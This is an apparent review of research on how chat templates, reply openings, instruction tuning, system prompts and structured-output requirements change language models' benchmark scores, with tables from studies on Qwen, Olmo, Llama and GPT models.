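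The most likely explanation is Westerhoff and colleagues' 50-token limit on replies, which leaves room for an answer but not for much working. A chat model that receives a question in a user's turn often starts to explain, and the limit then cuts it off before it gives a boxed answer. Under one templated prompt with no example, 91.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's replies had no box, and it scored 5.1 percent. When the experimenters supplied the first characters of the reply, every reply had a box and accuracy rose to 31.6 percent. An example in its own exchange has much the same effect, because it shows the model an assistant's turn containing only a boxed number. The cut-off probably also caused Qwen3-32B's score of 1.0 percent, though this is an inference from these other prompts.

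A test with a 50-token limit mostly measures how well a model answers without writing out its reasoning. With no template, increasing the limit to 1,024 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's average score over the five difficulty levels from 35.0 to 63.2 percent. If a template makes a model more likely to explain its reasoning, it should lower scores at 50 tokens and raise them at 32,768, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Running the same six models with and without the template at both limits would test this.

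Uncertainty about the template also affects published baselines. The code that Li and colleagues released for their work on skipping and repeating layers turns the template on for the three Qwen models they studied. When Westerhoff and colleagues turned it on, they got lower scores than the published scores at every difficulty level. With it off, they matched some of the published scores for two of the three models.

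### Base models

A base model has not been trained as an assistant, but a template might still help by making it clear that an answer should come next. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics problems, both without a template and with each of two templates, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply tried to answer or just continued the text. DeepSeek's R1 template describes in plain words a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering, and ends with an opening reasoning tag. The Qwen-Math template uses ChatML markers and a system prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

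The Llama and DeepSeek models answered questions more often with the R1 template than with no template. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the six models to answer without a template. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question even without one.

Liu and colleagues then scored the two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five tests: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They allowed 3,000 tokens per reply and also tried a prompt with four solved examples.

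| Prompt | 1.5B, average of five tests | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five tests | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 50.4% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 33.0% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 61.8% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

Prompting with the question alone gave the best results at both model sizes, even though the other prompts all included guidance on how to answer. With the R1 template, the 7-billion-parameter model scored zero on four tests and 0.1 percent on the fifth, below the much smaller model. The larger model could still do mathematics. The results don't separate wrong answers from missing ones, so failed answer extraction may partly explain its low scores.

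The paper's explanation concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included pairs of questions and answers from a chat model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers simply joined each question to its answer and trained the model to predict the whole passage. The probability of such a passage splits into two parts:

log P(question, answer) = log P(question) + log P(answer | question)

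Training on questions joined to their answers raises both the probability of the question and the probability of the answer given the question. A test with a bare question measures the second. A template puts unfamiliar tokens between the question and the answer. If this hypothesis is right, the Qwen models, like chat models, do best in the format they were trained on, which for them is no template.

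The paper couldn't check this directly without Qwen's data, so it built a rough imitation. It trained Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical web pages, and the model averaged 6.0 percent on the five tests. After more training on joined questions and answers, the average fell to 0.14 percent. A later round of training raised this second version to 20.7 percent, but raised the version without the joined text to only 14.8. The second version had evidently learned something useful that its earlier score didn't reflect. The later training used the R1 template, and if the earlier scores did too, the imitation reproduces the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's collapse. A score on bare questions would have tested the hypothesis more directly, but the paper doesn't give one for this model.

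Qwen's high scores on bare questions may reflect memorization. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, confirmed that the official chat template sharply lowers the MATH-500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a set of problems released in 2025, after Qwen's training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered 2 percent correctly. Much of MATH-500 was evidently in its training data. A bare problem resembles the text the model was trained on, so the template may have lowered scores by blocking recall of solutions while hardly affecting reasoning.

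The two papers' figures for Minerva Math allow a partial check of whether memorisation explains the template's harm. Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows almost no sign of having memorised this test. When given the first 60 percent of each question, it completed only one of 272. Yet Liu and colleagues found that its Minerva score fell from 21.3 percent with the bare question to 9.9 percent with the Qwen-Math template. The smaller model's score fell from 15.1 to 12.5 percent. The template can therefore do harm without memorised questions, although they may well have increased the harm on MATH-500.

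### Gains from reinforcement learning

A poor starting format causes trouble when researchers try to improve a base model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely. DeepSeek trained a base model this way to produce R1-Zero, and many groups did the same with Qwen2.5, partly because the method worked so well on those models.

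Researchers report the gain as the score after training minus the score before. By the end of training, the model has had a great deal of practice in the template. If the template suited it badly at the start, the reported gain combines two things:

after − before in the template = (after − before in the best format) + (before in the best format − before in the template)

The first bracket is improvement over what the base model could already do. The second is the initial cost of the template, which the model recovers as it learns the format. Liu and colleagues trained two models, named Oat-Zero, for which both can be calculated from the five-test averages:

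| | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Base model, question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.1% | 51.4% |
| Apparent gain | 17.9 points | 24.9 points |
| Gain over the question alone | 9.0 points | 13.2 points |
| Recovered cost of the template | 8.9 points | 11.7 points |

About half of each apparent gain comes from the template lowering the base model's score. Measuring the base models under the R1 template instead would show gains of 34.2 and 51.4 points for the same trained models, with about three quarters of each gain due to the template.

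The paper also reports reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model in all three formats. The starting scores were far apart, but with a suitable set of training questions every version ended near 40 percent. With the Qwen-Math template, the best final result came from training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and accuracy on the much harder tests nearly doubled. Grade-school problems can hardly teach olympiad mathematics, so the model probably already had the methods it needed and learned to use them inside the template. With the R1 template, which suited the model worst, narrow question sets led to lower final scores.

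Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the Oat-Zero models with repeated runs. The larger model had scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 in its original single run, but averaged 28.0 percent over ten. The overall gains over the base models were more reproducible. On the same five benchmarks, though with fewer AMC questions, the larger model averaged 50.4 percent and its base model 37.5, a difference of 12.9 points. For the smaller model the difference was 12.2 points. The gains remained substantial even though both base models scored far higher than they had under the Qwen-Math template. On AIME 2025, a newer competition, there was almost no gain: the larger model scored 8.8 percent and its base model 8.7.

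Wu and colleagues take a stronger position. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared its progress on MATH-500 with the base model's score on questions without a template. They conclude that most of the apparent gain only brought the model up to that score, and they attribute it to recall of memorised problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained on the template, gained little from the same training. Random rewards also improved the base model's score, though they did not help Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A reward that ignores correctness can't teach mathematics, so the improvement must have come from skill or stored solutions the Qwen model already had.

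Another experiment from the same year compared a reward for correct answers with a reward for format alone. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding correct answers did better by 7.4 points on MATH-500, so learning the format doesn't explain everything. That is compatible with a weaker version of what Wu and colleagues conclude. The Oat-Zero figures for MATH-500 fall in between:

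- The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 33.0 to 74.2 percent, and 28.8 of those 41.2 points were the cost of the template.
- The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50.6 to 80.0 percent, and 18.4 of those 29.4 points were the cost of the template.

This leaves 12.4 and 11.0 points that the template can't explain. Because the model had partly memorised the test, these gains could still reflect better recall. To rule that out, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems with random numbers, which no training set could have contained. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, beyond what the base model could reach. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve accuracy in ways that format and memory don't explain, although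 long arithmetic is a narrower skill than solving competition problems.

### Two opening tokens

The tokens around the point where the template ends and the reply begins can affect accuracy more than everything before them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) left the prompt unchanged and fixed only the first two tokens of the reply. For Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, the best opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised the model's MATH-500 score from 42 to 78 percent, slightly above the 75 percent of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the best opening was "Alright" and a comma, which raised the score from 72 to 87 percent.

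The idea came from a pattern in Olmo's ordinary replies. Half of its correct answers began with the full stop and line breaks, compared with 14 percent of its incorrect ones. Given an overall accuracy of 42 percent, replies with that opening must have been right about 72 percent of the time and all others about 30 percent. Forcing the opening on every problem rules out the possibility that this gap arose because the model opened that way on easier problems, since the same problems are then compared with and without it.

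To avoid choosing an opening by luck, Wang and colleagues listed 20 that the model was already fairly likely to write and tried each on 30 training problems, with 16 replies per problem. They chose the one that produced the most agreement among replies to the same problem, without looking at the correct answers. Olmo's chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings on MATH-500. Each model used one opening for all five tests, four in mathematics and one in programming. Qwen3-14B improved on the mathematics tests but not on the programming test.

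The openings contain no instruction to reason and no hint about the problem. They lead to longer replies, in Olmo's case 6,700 tokens on average instead of 4,800, and longer reasoning often helps. But some other openings doubled the length and scored below the model's ordinary replies. When the experimenters cut all replies off at the same point, the "Okay" opening was still ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. *Beyond the Opening*, another study from October 2026, changes only the first token of reasoning already under way, keeps the rest, and measures how much more the model writes. It counts unfinished reasoning as wrong, so an opening that lengthens the reasoning could also lower a model's score under a tight limit.

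Reinforcement learning also favoured these openings. During training, the probability of the effective opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues then gave the base and trained models the same preceding text and compared their predictions token by token. The models differed most over the first two tokens and largely agreed after that. When the base version of Olmo continued from an opening written by the trained version, it matched the trained version's accuracy. The base model scores 42 on its own and 78 with two fixed tokens, while the trained model scores 75. Subtracting the effect of the fixed tokens, as in the previous section, therefore leaves none of training's apparent 33-point gain. This applies to the training runs in the paper, and longer or broader training may add more.

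The experiments also tested whether an opening word's effect comes from the training data. In the data from a late stage of Olmo's training, 83 percent of the artificial reasoning examples begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and reran a shortened version of the stage. Before the change, the model scored 2.4 percent on MATH-500 when its replies had to start with "Chicken", and on one problem it made up a question about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one it was given. After the change, it scored 37.2 percent with "Chicken" and 38.3 percent with "Okay", which still worked because the model had also learned it at an earlier stage. When a further edit replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short exercises, the model responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2 percent.

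Liu and colleagues could only guess at Qwen's training data. This experiment changed the training data and found that a word's effect appeared or disappeared as a result, which makes their guess more plausible. If one word can make a 38 percent difference or none, depending on what followed it in training, the effect of a template's markers and reasoning tag could plausibly depend on training in the same way.

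### When the template helps, harms or makes no difference

A chat template should raise accuracy when the model learned to solve problems in that format, or when a base model would otherwise continue the question instead of answering it. It should lower accuracy when the model learned math from text in a different format, as Qwen2.5-Math apparently did, or when the template leads the model to write an explanation that the length limit cuts off.

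The choice of template should matter much less once a model has been trained enough in the format used to test it. That would explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended near 40 percent accuracy in all three formats after reinforcement learning on suitable questions.

No single template setting suits every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise always using the proper template for instruction-tuned models, which is sound if the token limit lets replies finish. Using a template with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have lowered its average from 38.2 to 26.5 percent. Westerhoff and colleagues used no template for their 50-token replies, and Qwen3-32B scored 16.6 points lower than it did with the best templated prompt in the same paper. Before training a base model, a tester can score it on questions alone, in the intended template and with a few different openings, then measure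 the gain from training against the highest of these scores. The extra runs need little compute compared with the training.

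## Does instruction tuning remove ability or tie it to a format?

GPT-4o recovered much of its chess ability under better prompts, and Qwen2.5-Math did better on bare questions than inside its template. Both results raise the question of what happens to a base model's abilities when developers train it further as an assistant. One hypothesis is that this training overwrites some of those abilities. The same weights store everything the model can do, so changing them to improve chat replies may damage something else. The other hypothesis is that the abilities survive but come to depend on the format. The chat template, or a typical request, triggers the newly learned way of responding, and other prompts bring back the older behaviour.

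The hypotheses make different predictions about a tuned model tested without its template. Let b be the base model's score, t the tuned model's score inside the template, and u the tuned model's score without it. If tuning lowered the score, the share of the loss that removing the template recovers is

(u − t) / (b − t)

The share should be near 0 if instruction tuning overwrote the ability and near 1 if the ability depends completely on the template. By the lower-bound argument, a share near 0 is weaker evidence of overwriting than a share near 1 is of dependence on the template. Changing an instruction while keeping the template gives a similar test.

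OpenAI described losses of this kind in 2022, when it introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The new model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax". OpenAI made most of the losses smaller by mixing pretraining text into the later training. This result fits both hypotheses, since the pretraining text could have protected stored abilities or kept the model used to prompts that don't look like chat.

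### The same weights with and without the template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Price of Format*. They trained the base model Llama 3.2 3B on a public collection of instructions and replies in a chat template. They then tested the same weights with the template and with the bare task on HumanEval (short programming problems), WebQuestions (factual questions), WSC273 (identifying which noun a pronoun refers to) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check).

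| Test | Base model | Tuned, template | Tuned, no template | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 96% |
| HumanEval | 25.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% | more than all |
| WSC273 | 81.7% | 74.0% | 79.1% | 67% |
| MMLU | 54.1% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 2% |
| GSM8K | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% | no loss |
| IFEval | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% | no loss |

Neither hypothesis fits every row. Without the template, the loss on WebQuestions almost vanishes, but the loss on MMLU remains. Tuning also raised the scores on word problems and on following instructions (the last two rows), and both gains disappear without the template. Much of tuning's effect on this model, both gains and losses, therefore appeared only in the format it was tuned in.

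Some of the recovery may come from the scoring, since an automatic check can miss a right answer inside a chat-style reply. The WSC273 figure is also rough because the difference between the two prompts is only 14 questions.

The low scores do not depend on special tokens. Yun and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same instructions without chat markers. This copy scored 12.8 percent on HumanEval in its own plain format, even lower than the first copy scored inside its template. A bare prompt helped the first copy because that prompt differed from the format used in tuning.

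They also tried a version of OpenAI's earlier fix, making a third of the training data resemble pretraining text. With the template, the WSC273 score rose to 80.6 percent, close to the base model's. WebQuestions recovered only to 4.9 percent, MMLU barely changed, and HumanEval fell further, to 11.0 percent.

### Loss of variety

*The Price of Format* mainly studies variety in open-ended writing. Yun and colleagues asked a tuned model 1,024 times for a random news item. The bare request produced stories about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the same request inside the chat template produced mostly science news. They also compared prompts with and without the template for five tuned models on nine tasks. For most tasks, they converted each reply to a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs of replies to the same prompt. Replies were more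 varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories, the average distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept it well below that of the bare request. Choosing words more randomly helped less inside the template than outside it. Asking for creativity inside the template brought the variety of news topics almost to the level of the bare request, but it made book recommendations more repetitive. However, a separate model rated the templated replies higher in quality.

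These comparisons show that the template suppresses variety in a tuned model, but not how much of the base model's variety returns without it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the base model with later versions on 15 tasks, using Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy from every training stage. The average distance between replies fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the reasoning version and 0.11 in the ordinary chat version. A version trained only by reinforcement learning, without imitating example replies, kept 93 percent of the base model's variety.

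Karouzos and colleagues then stopped the reasoning version from writing out its reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning block. Accuracy on hard tasks fell and variety did not return. They conclude that the loss is in the weights and that changes made when the model is used cannot repair it. The experiment supports that conclusion for the reasoning format, but it kept the role markers that Yun and colleagues removed, so the two results are compatible. Some of the decline in variety was also harmless, because it came from losing incorrect answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38 percent of the decline remained after Karouzos and colleagues excluded incorrect answers.

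### GPT-5 and unasked advice

An instruction can also bring back behaviour that seems to have gone. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in three-turn conversations with a simulated person who needed emotional support. A language model graded the replies from 1 to 10 on nine measures, including whether the model held back advice when the person wanted to be heard. On that measure, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below its predecessor, GPT-4.1. Its average across all nine fell by only 0.32, so an overall score would not have shown the change.

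Huang and colleagues then instructed the model in the system prompt to reflect and validate, and to advise only when asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gained 0.75 points, which could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues argue that a single instruction could not restore a lost ability, so training must have suppressed the ability rather than removed it.

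The size of the recovery depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave GPT-5's ordinary replies unusually low marks, measured the 3.46-point gain. Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, measured gains of 1.67 and 1.50, about 46 percent as much on average. All three gains are statistically significant, so the instruction worked, but the claim that GPT-5 overtook its predecessor is based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, which showed the largest gain.

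It is also debatable whether GPT-5 recovered an ability. A model needs little skill to withhold advice when told to. It is harder to notice from the conversation alone that a distressed person wants to be heard, and the instruction largely removes the need to. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 can write supportive replies without advice and that it doesn't do so by default. An experimenter could test whether the model recognizes what people want by adding people who want practical help but don't say so, and checking whether it treats the two groups differently under a neutral prompt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are also separate models, not a base model and its tuned version, so comparing them can't show which part of training changed the default.

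### A deficit that depended on the length of the answer

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models from three companies to reason in Greek. All 12 trained versions they compared did worse than the original models on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter as the answer, the trained versions did 1.7 points better than the originals. They then withdrew their claim that the training had made the models forget things they knew.

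On 300 questions, 1.7 points is only five questions, so it is safer to say that the deficit disappeared than that the score improved. Asking for a letter removes both the long Greek reasoning and the final line used for scoring, so the retest doesn't show which of them had lowered the score. Many of the trained models often left out that line. On a larger commonsense test with reasoning, the released Qwen version scored 75.8 percent and its original scored 82.4, a gap of 6.6 points. Among replies that included the requested line, the gap was 4.0 points. Gaps of this size are hard to interpret, because training one configuration three times with different random seeds changed its overall score by 7.7 points.

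The letter-only format removed a false sign of forgetting on one subject, but it would have been a bad choice for logic questions. It lowered the original model's logic score to 29.6 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, presumably because those problems need written working. A tester who used only this format might have wrongly concluded that the original model couldn't do logic, and could not have told whether training had damaged the skill.

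The study also found that one model kept an ability that instructions could not bring out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos told the original Qwen model to reason in English about 1,000 Greek questions, and it always did. A version trained to reason only in Greek never did, however they phrased the instruction. But when the question was in English, that version reasoned in English 99.3 percent of the time. Anyone who tested it only on Greek questions would have concluded that it had lost the ability.

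### Two voices in one set of weights

The chat template can change how a model talks about itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" With the template, the tuned models disclaimed feelings or abilities in 53 percent of replies and described experiences of their own, in phrases such as "I feel", in 1 percent. Without it, disclaimers fell to 36 percent and descriptions of experience rose to 15 percent. All eight models changed in the same direction.

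This result shows that one set of weights can hold several modes of response and that the format helps select among them, as the second hypothesis requires. It concerns style rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that removing a template restores any skill, and neither voice is evidence of what a model experiences.

Even without the template, the tuned models still behaved differently from the base models. Base models disclaimed in 12 percent of replies, so the template accounts for 17 of the 41 percentage points between base and tuned models, and the other 24 remain without it. The tuned models without a template also spoke of their own experiences more often than the base models did (15 percent against 5.5), so at least part of that tendency came from tuning.

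*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts that contradict what a model learned in pretraining. Tuned models follow a terse false statement less than their base versions do, but they still follow a fluent false passage. The same internal components handle the conflict before and after tuning, so tuning seems to have changed only the conditions under which the model relies on the prompt.

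### Abilities that no format has recovered

Some abilities lost in instruction tuning have not returned with any prompt researchers have tried so far. One is the ability to override a strong expectation with information in the prompt, for instance to predict how a particular person will answer a survey question from that person's earlier answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this in-context steerability and distinguish it from the more familiar use of solved examples to cue a task the model has already learned. They compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

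Sorensen and colleagues tested each tuned model with the base model's plain layout and two chat layouts, and counted only the best result. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on steerability and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability with solved examples, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Because the plain layout was one of the options, dropping the chat template did not eliminate the losses on steerability.

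Calibration is another loss that mostly stays when the template goes. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80 percent. The usual measure sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured this error for six models in base and tuned versions. Tuning raised it by 13.1 percentage points, and adding the chat template raised it by another 2.7, although accuracy improved slightly at both steps. Removing the template would therefore undo about a sixth of the total increase in error. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are also more confident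 in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

The effect of instruction tuning on calibration varies between models. Sorensen and colleagues found that calibration got worse on all five datasets for the tuned Gemma and Qwen models but improved on four of the five for Llama. Base models can be poorly calibrated too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

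The most persistent failure is in random choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A every time. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed probabilities, so a perfect match scores 0 and this case scores 0.3. With eight prompts, including worked demonstrations and step-by-step procedures, the average distance over five tasks stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution or list a set of examples in one reply, the distance was 0.03.

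Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, can't fix this. On some tasks, GPT-4o gave its most likely answer such a high probability that a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

The base models were unreliable too, but tuning made the problem worse in all three families where Jang and colleagues could compare base and tuned versions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.54. In OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the makers of Olmo 3, it rose at every stage of training after the first. When Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added only a fraction of the weight changes from tuning to the base model, the distance grew with the fraction. The weights therefore matter, but these experiments don't rule out dependence on the format. GPT-4o's interface puts every request into a chat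 format, so none of the eight prompts tested the model without one.

### Retraining as a further test

When every prompt fails to elicit an ability, a small amount of retraining can help show whether any of it survives. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately caused a loss by training models on questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding the choice that fits one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models came to prefer that side, as intended. They also gradually stopped choosing the other side when the prompt told them to, and usually could no longer identify which answer expressed it.

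After the original training, Llama 3.1 scored near zero on both following and recognising the opposing view. Dierking and colleagues then trained it briefly on recognition questions alone, and both scores rose above 90 percent on questions outside the training set. The model largely kept its new preference. The two kinds of question have similar wording, which may account for some of the transfer. At some stages of the original training, models that no longer picked the opposing option in multiple choice could still argue for it in free text, but this ability also declined with more training.

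Sorensen and colleagues got a similar recovery from ordinary tuned models by training them on 38,800 sequences from tasks with many valid answers. They then tested the models on other tasks, asking for 100 answers with a description and three examples. The tuned models averaged 20.7 different valid answers before this training and 45.2 after it, slightly above the 44.2 of base models without it. Base models given the same training averaged 49.2, so models that started from tuned weights still did slightly worse.

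If a tuned model recovers an ability after a few training updates, tuning probably did not erase everything the ability depends on. Recovery after thousands of examples is weaker evidence, because the model may have relearned the skill from scratch. A fair control would train a comparable model that never had the ability on the same examples and compare how fast the two improve.

The evidence suggests that instruction tuning reduces steerability and calibration by changing the weights in a way that prompts can't reverse, though the retraining results suggest that much of what these abilities depend on survives. No prompt tried so far has restored the ability to choose randomly. People who can only prompt the model can't in practice use such abilities, but those who can download and fine-tune it may recover them with little training.

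## Do system prompts and answer-format instructions cost accuracy?

Most prompts contain more than a question and a chat template. Many open with a role line, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or "You are an expert in mathematics". A longer system prompt adds instructions, which can be written in plain text, Markdown (symbols that mark headings and lists) or a data format such as JSON or YAML. The prompt may also require the answer in a particular format. Controlled tests suggest that role lines seldom change accuracy much and that no layout is best for every model. Requiring a particular answer format can lower accuracy by dozens of points, mostly when it keeps the model from working through the problem before it answers.

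### Role lines

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend, on 2,410 MMLU questions. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the person it was talking to. Across open models from four families, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy compared with the question alone, a few lowered it, and none significantly raised it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles.

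For an individual question, though, one role might lead to the right answer where another didn't. Picking the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy significantly, but that requires the answer key, as did the lucky search over prompts described earlier. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, even with trained classifiers, they often did no better than choosing at random.

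Later work is slightly more favourable to expert roles. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that they usually raise accuracy or make no significant difference. Irrelevant details about the persona did far more harm, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst cases. The remedies they tried worked only for the largest models. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) still calls the findings on personas mixed. Some of the favourable studies it cites measured whether a model stays in character, which assigning a role can improve without making its answers more accurate.

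A test on GPT-4o also found little effect. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the persona in the system prompt on eight reasoning tests, with answers in one of three data formats (JSON, YAML or XML). The persona had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5 percent level in 2 of the 24 combinations of test and format, and chance alone would produce about one.

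### The layout of instructions

In 2024, He and colleagues compared system prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Prompt Design at Scale* reports that they found no format was best in every case, and that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the format.

*Prompt Design at Scale* tested five newer models on prompts written in plain text, Markdown, prose and tables, but not JSON or YAML. In one experiment, each model had to follow 10 to 160 rules while writing a short essay. A program could check each rule, such as a required first word or a forbidden word. Gemini Flash's failures with prose and tables occurred in this experiment. For the other models, the number of rules mattered far more than their layout. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 percent of essays when there were ten rules, in 24 percent when there were 40, and in none when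 there were 80. The clearest difference between plain text and Markdown was for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which followed 4.8 percentage points more of the rules in plain text when there were 160.

Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's turn often affected compliance more than changing their layout did. With 160 rules, the move raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, while Sonnet 5's hardly changed. A tester who compares two models through different interfaces, only one of which accepts a system prompt, could mistake this effect for a difference in ability.

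The other experiment asked for facts from an invented encyclopedia, which no model could have seen in training. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered almost perfectly in every layout. Large differences appeared only in longer texts:

| Model and nominal length | Plain text | Markdown | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, 128,000 tokens | 38.3% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
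| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 86.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini Flash, 512,000 tokens | 93.3% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Plain text was the worst layout for Haiku and the best for Sonnet 5. The plain version used the fewest tokens, so length doesn't explain Haiku's result. Three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers under Markdown were statements that the text contained too little information, so the layout partly affected whether the model attempted an answer. Small differences are unreliable because each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times. The two experiments measure rule-following and recall, and don't show whether layout affects reasoning.

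### The dispute over structured answers

Programs that use a model's output need it in a predictable form, so programmers often ask for JSON that follows a schema, a list of named fields. They can put the request in the prompt and hope that the model complies. They can also use constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break the required form:

P_constrained(token) ∝ P(token) if the token is allowed, and 0 otherwise

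Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that restricting the answer format damages reasoning. They tested five models, mostly with nine variations of each prompt, and used a language model to extract the answers. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0 percent in free text, 74.7 percent when the prompt simply asked for JSON, and 49.3 percent when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87.0 to 23.4 percent when the prompt specified the fields. Parsing errors, which affected 60 percent of Claude's JSON replies on this test, may explain much of its drop, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no such errors.

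JSON answers often matched or beat free text on classification tasks, and the format clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, blamed the prompts. Kurt's company, .txt, specialises in structured generation, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the criticism was specific. One of the prompts for JSON output told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and retested Llama 3 8B on three tasks. Structured output scored 78 percent against 77 for unstructured output on GSM8K, 77 against 73 on Last Letter (giving the last letters of four names), and 44 against 41 on Shuffled Objects (tracking who holds what after a series of swaps). These results show no loss from structured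 output, but even the largest gap, on Last Letter, is only six questions out of 150, which is too small to establish a gain.

However, Kurt's "unstructured" prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON, so the only difference was whether the software enforced it. The comparison therefore shows that enforcement didn't hurt accuracy when the prompt already asked for JSON, but it can't show whether asking for JSON hurts accuracy. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and rewrote the unstructured prompts to ask for ordinary text. Llama 3 8B still did about equally well with structured and unstructured output.

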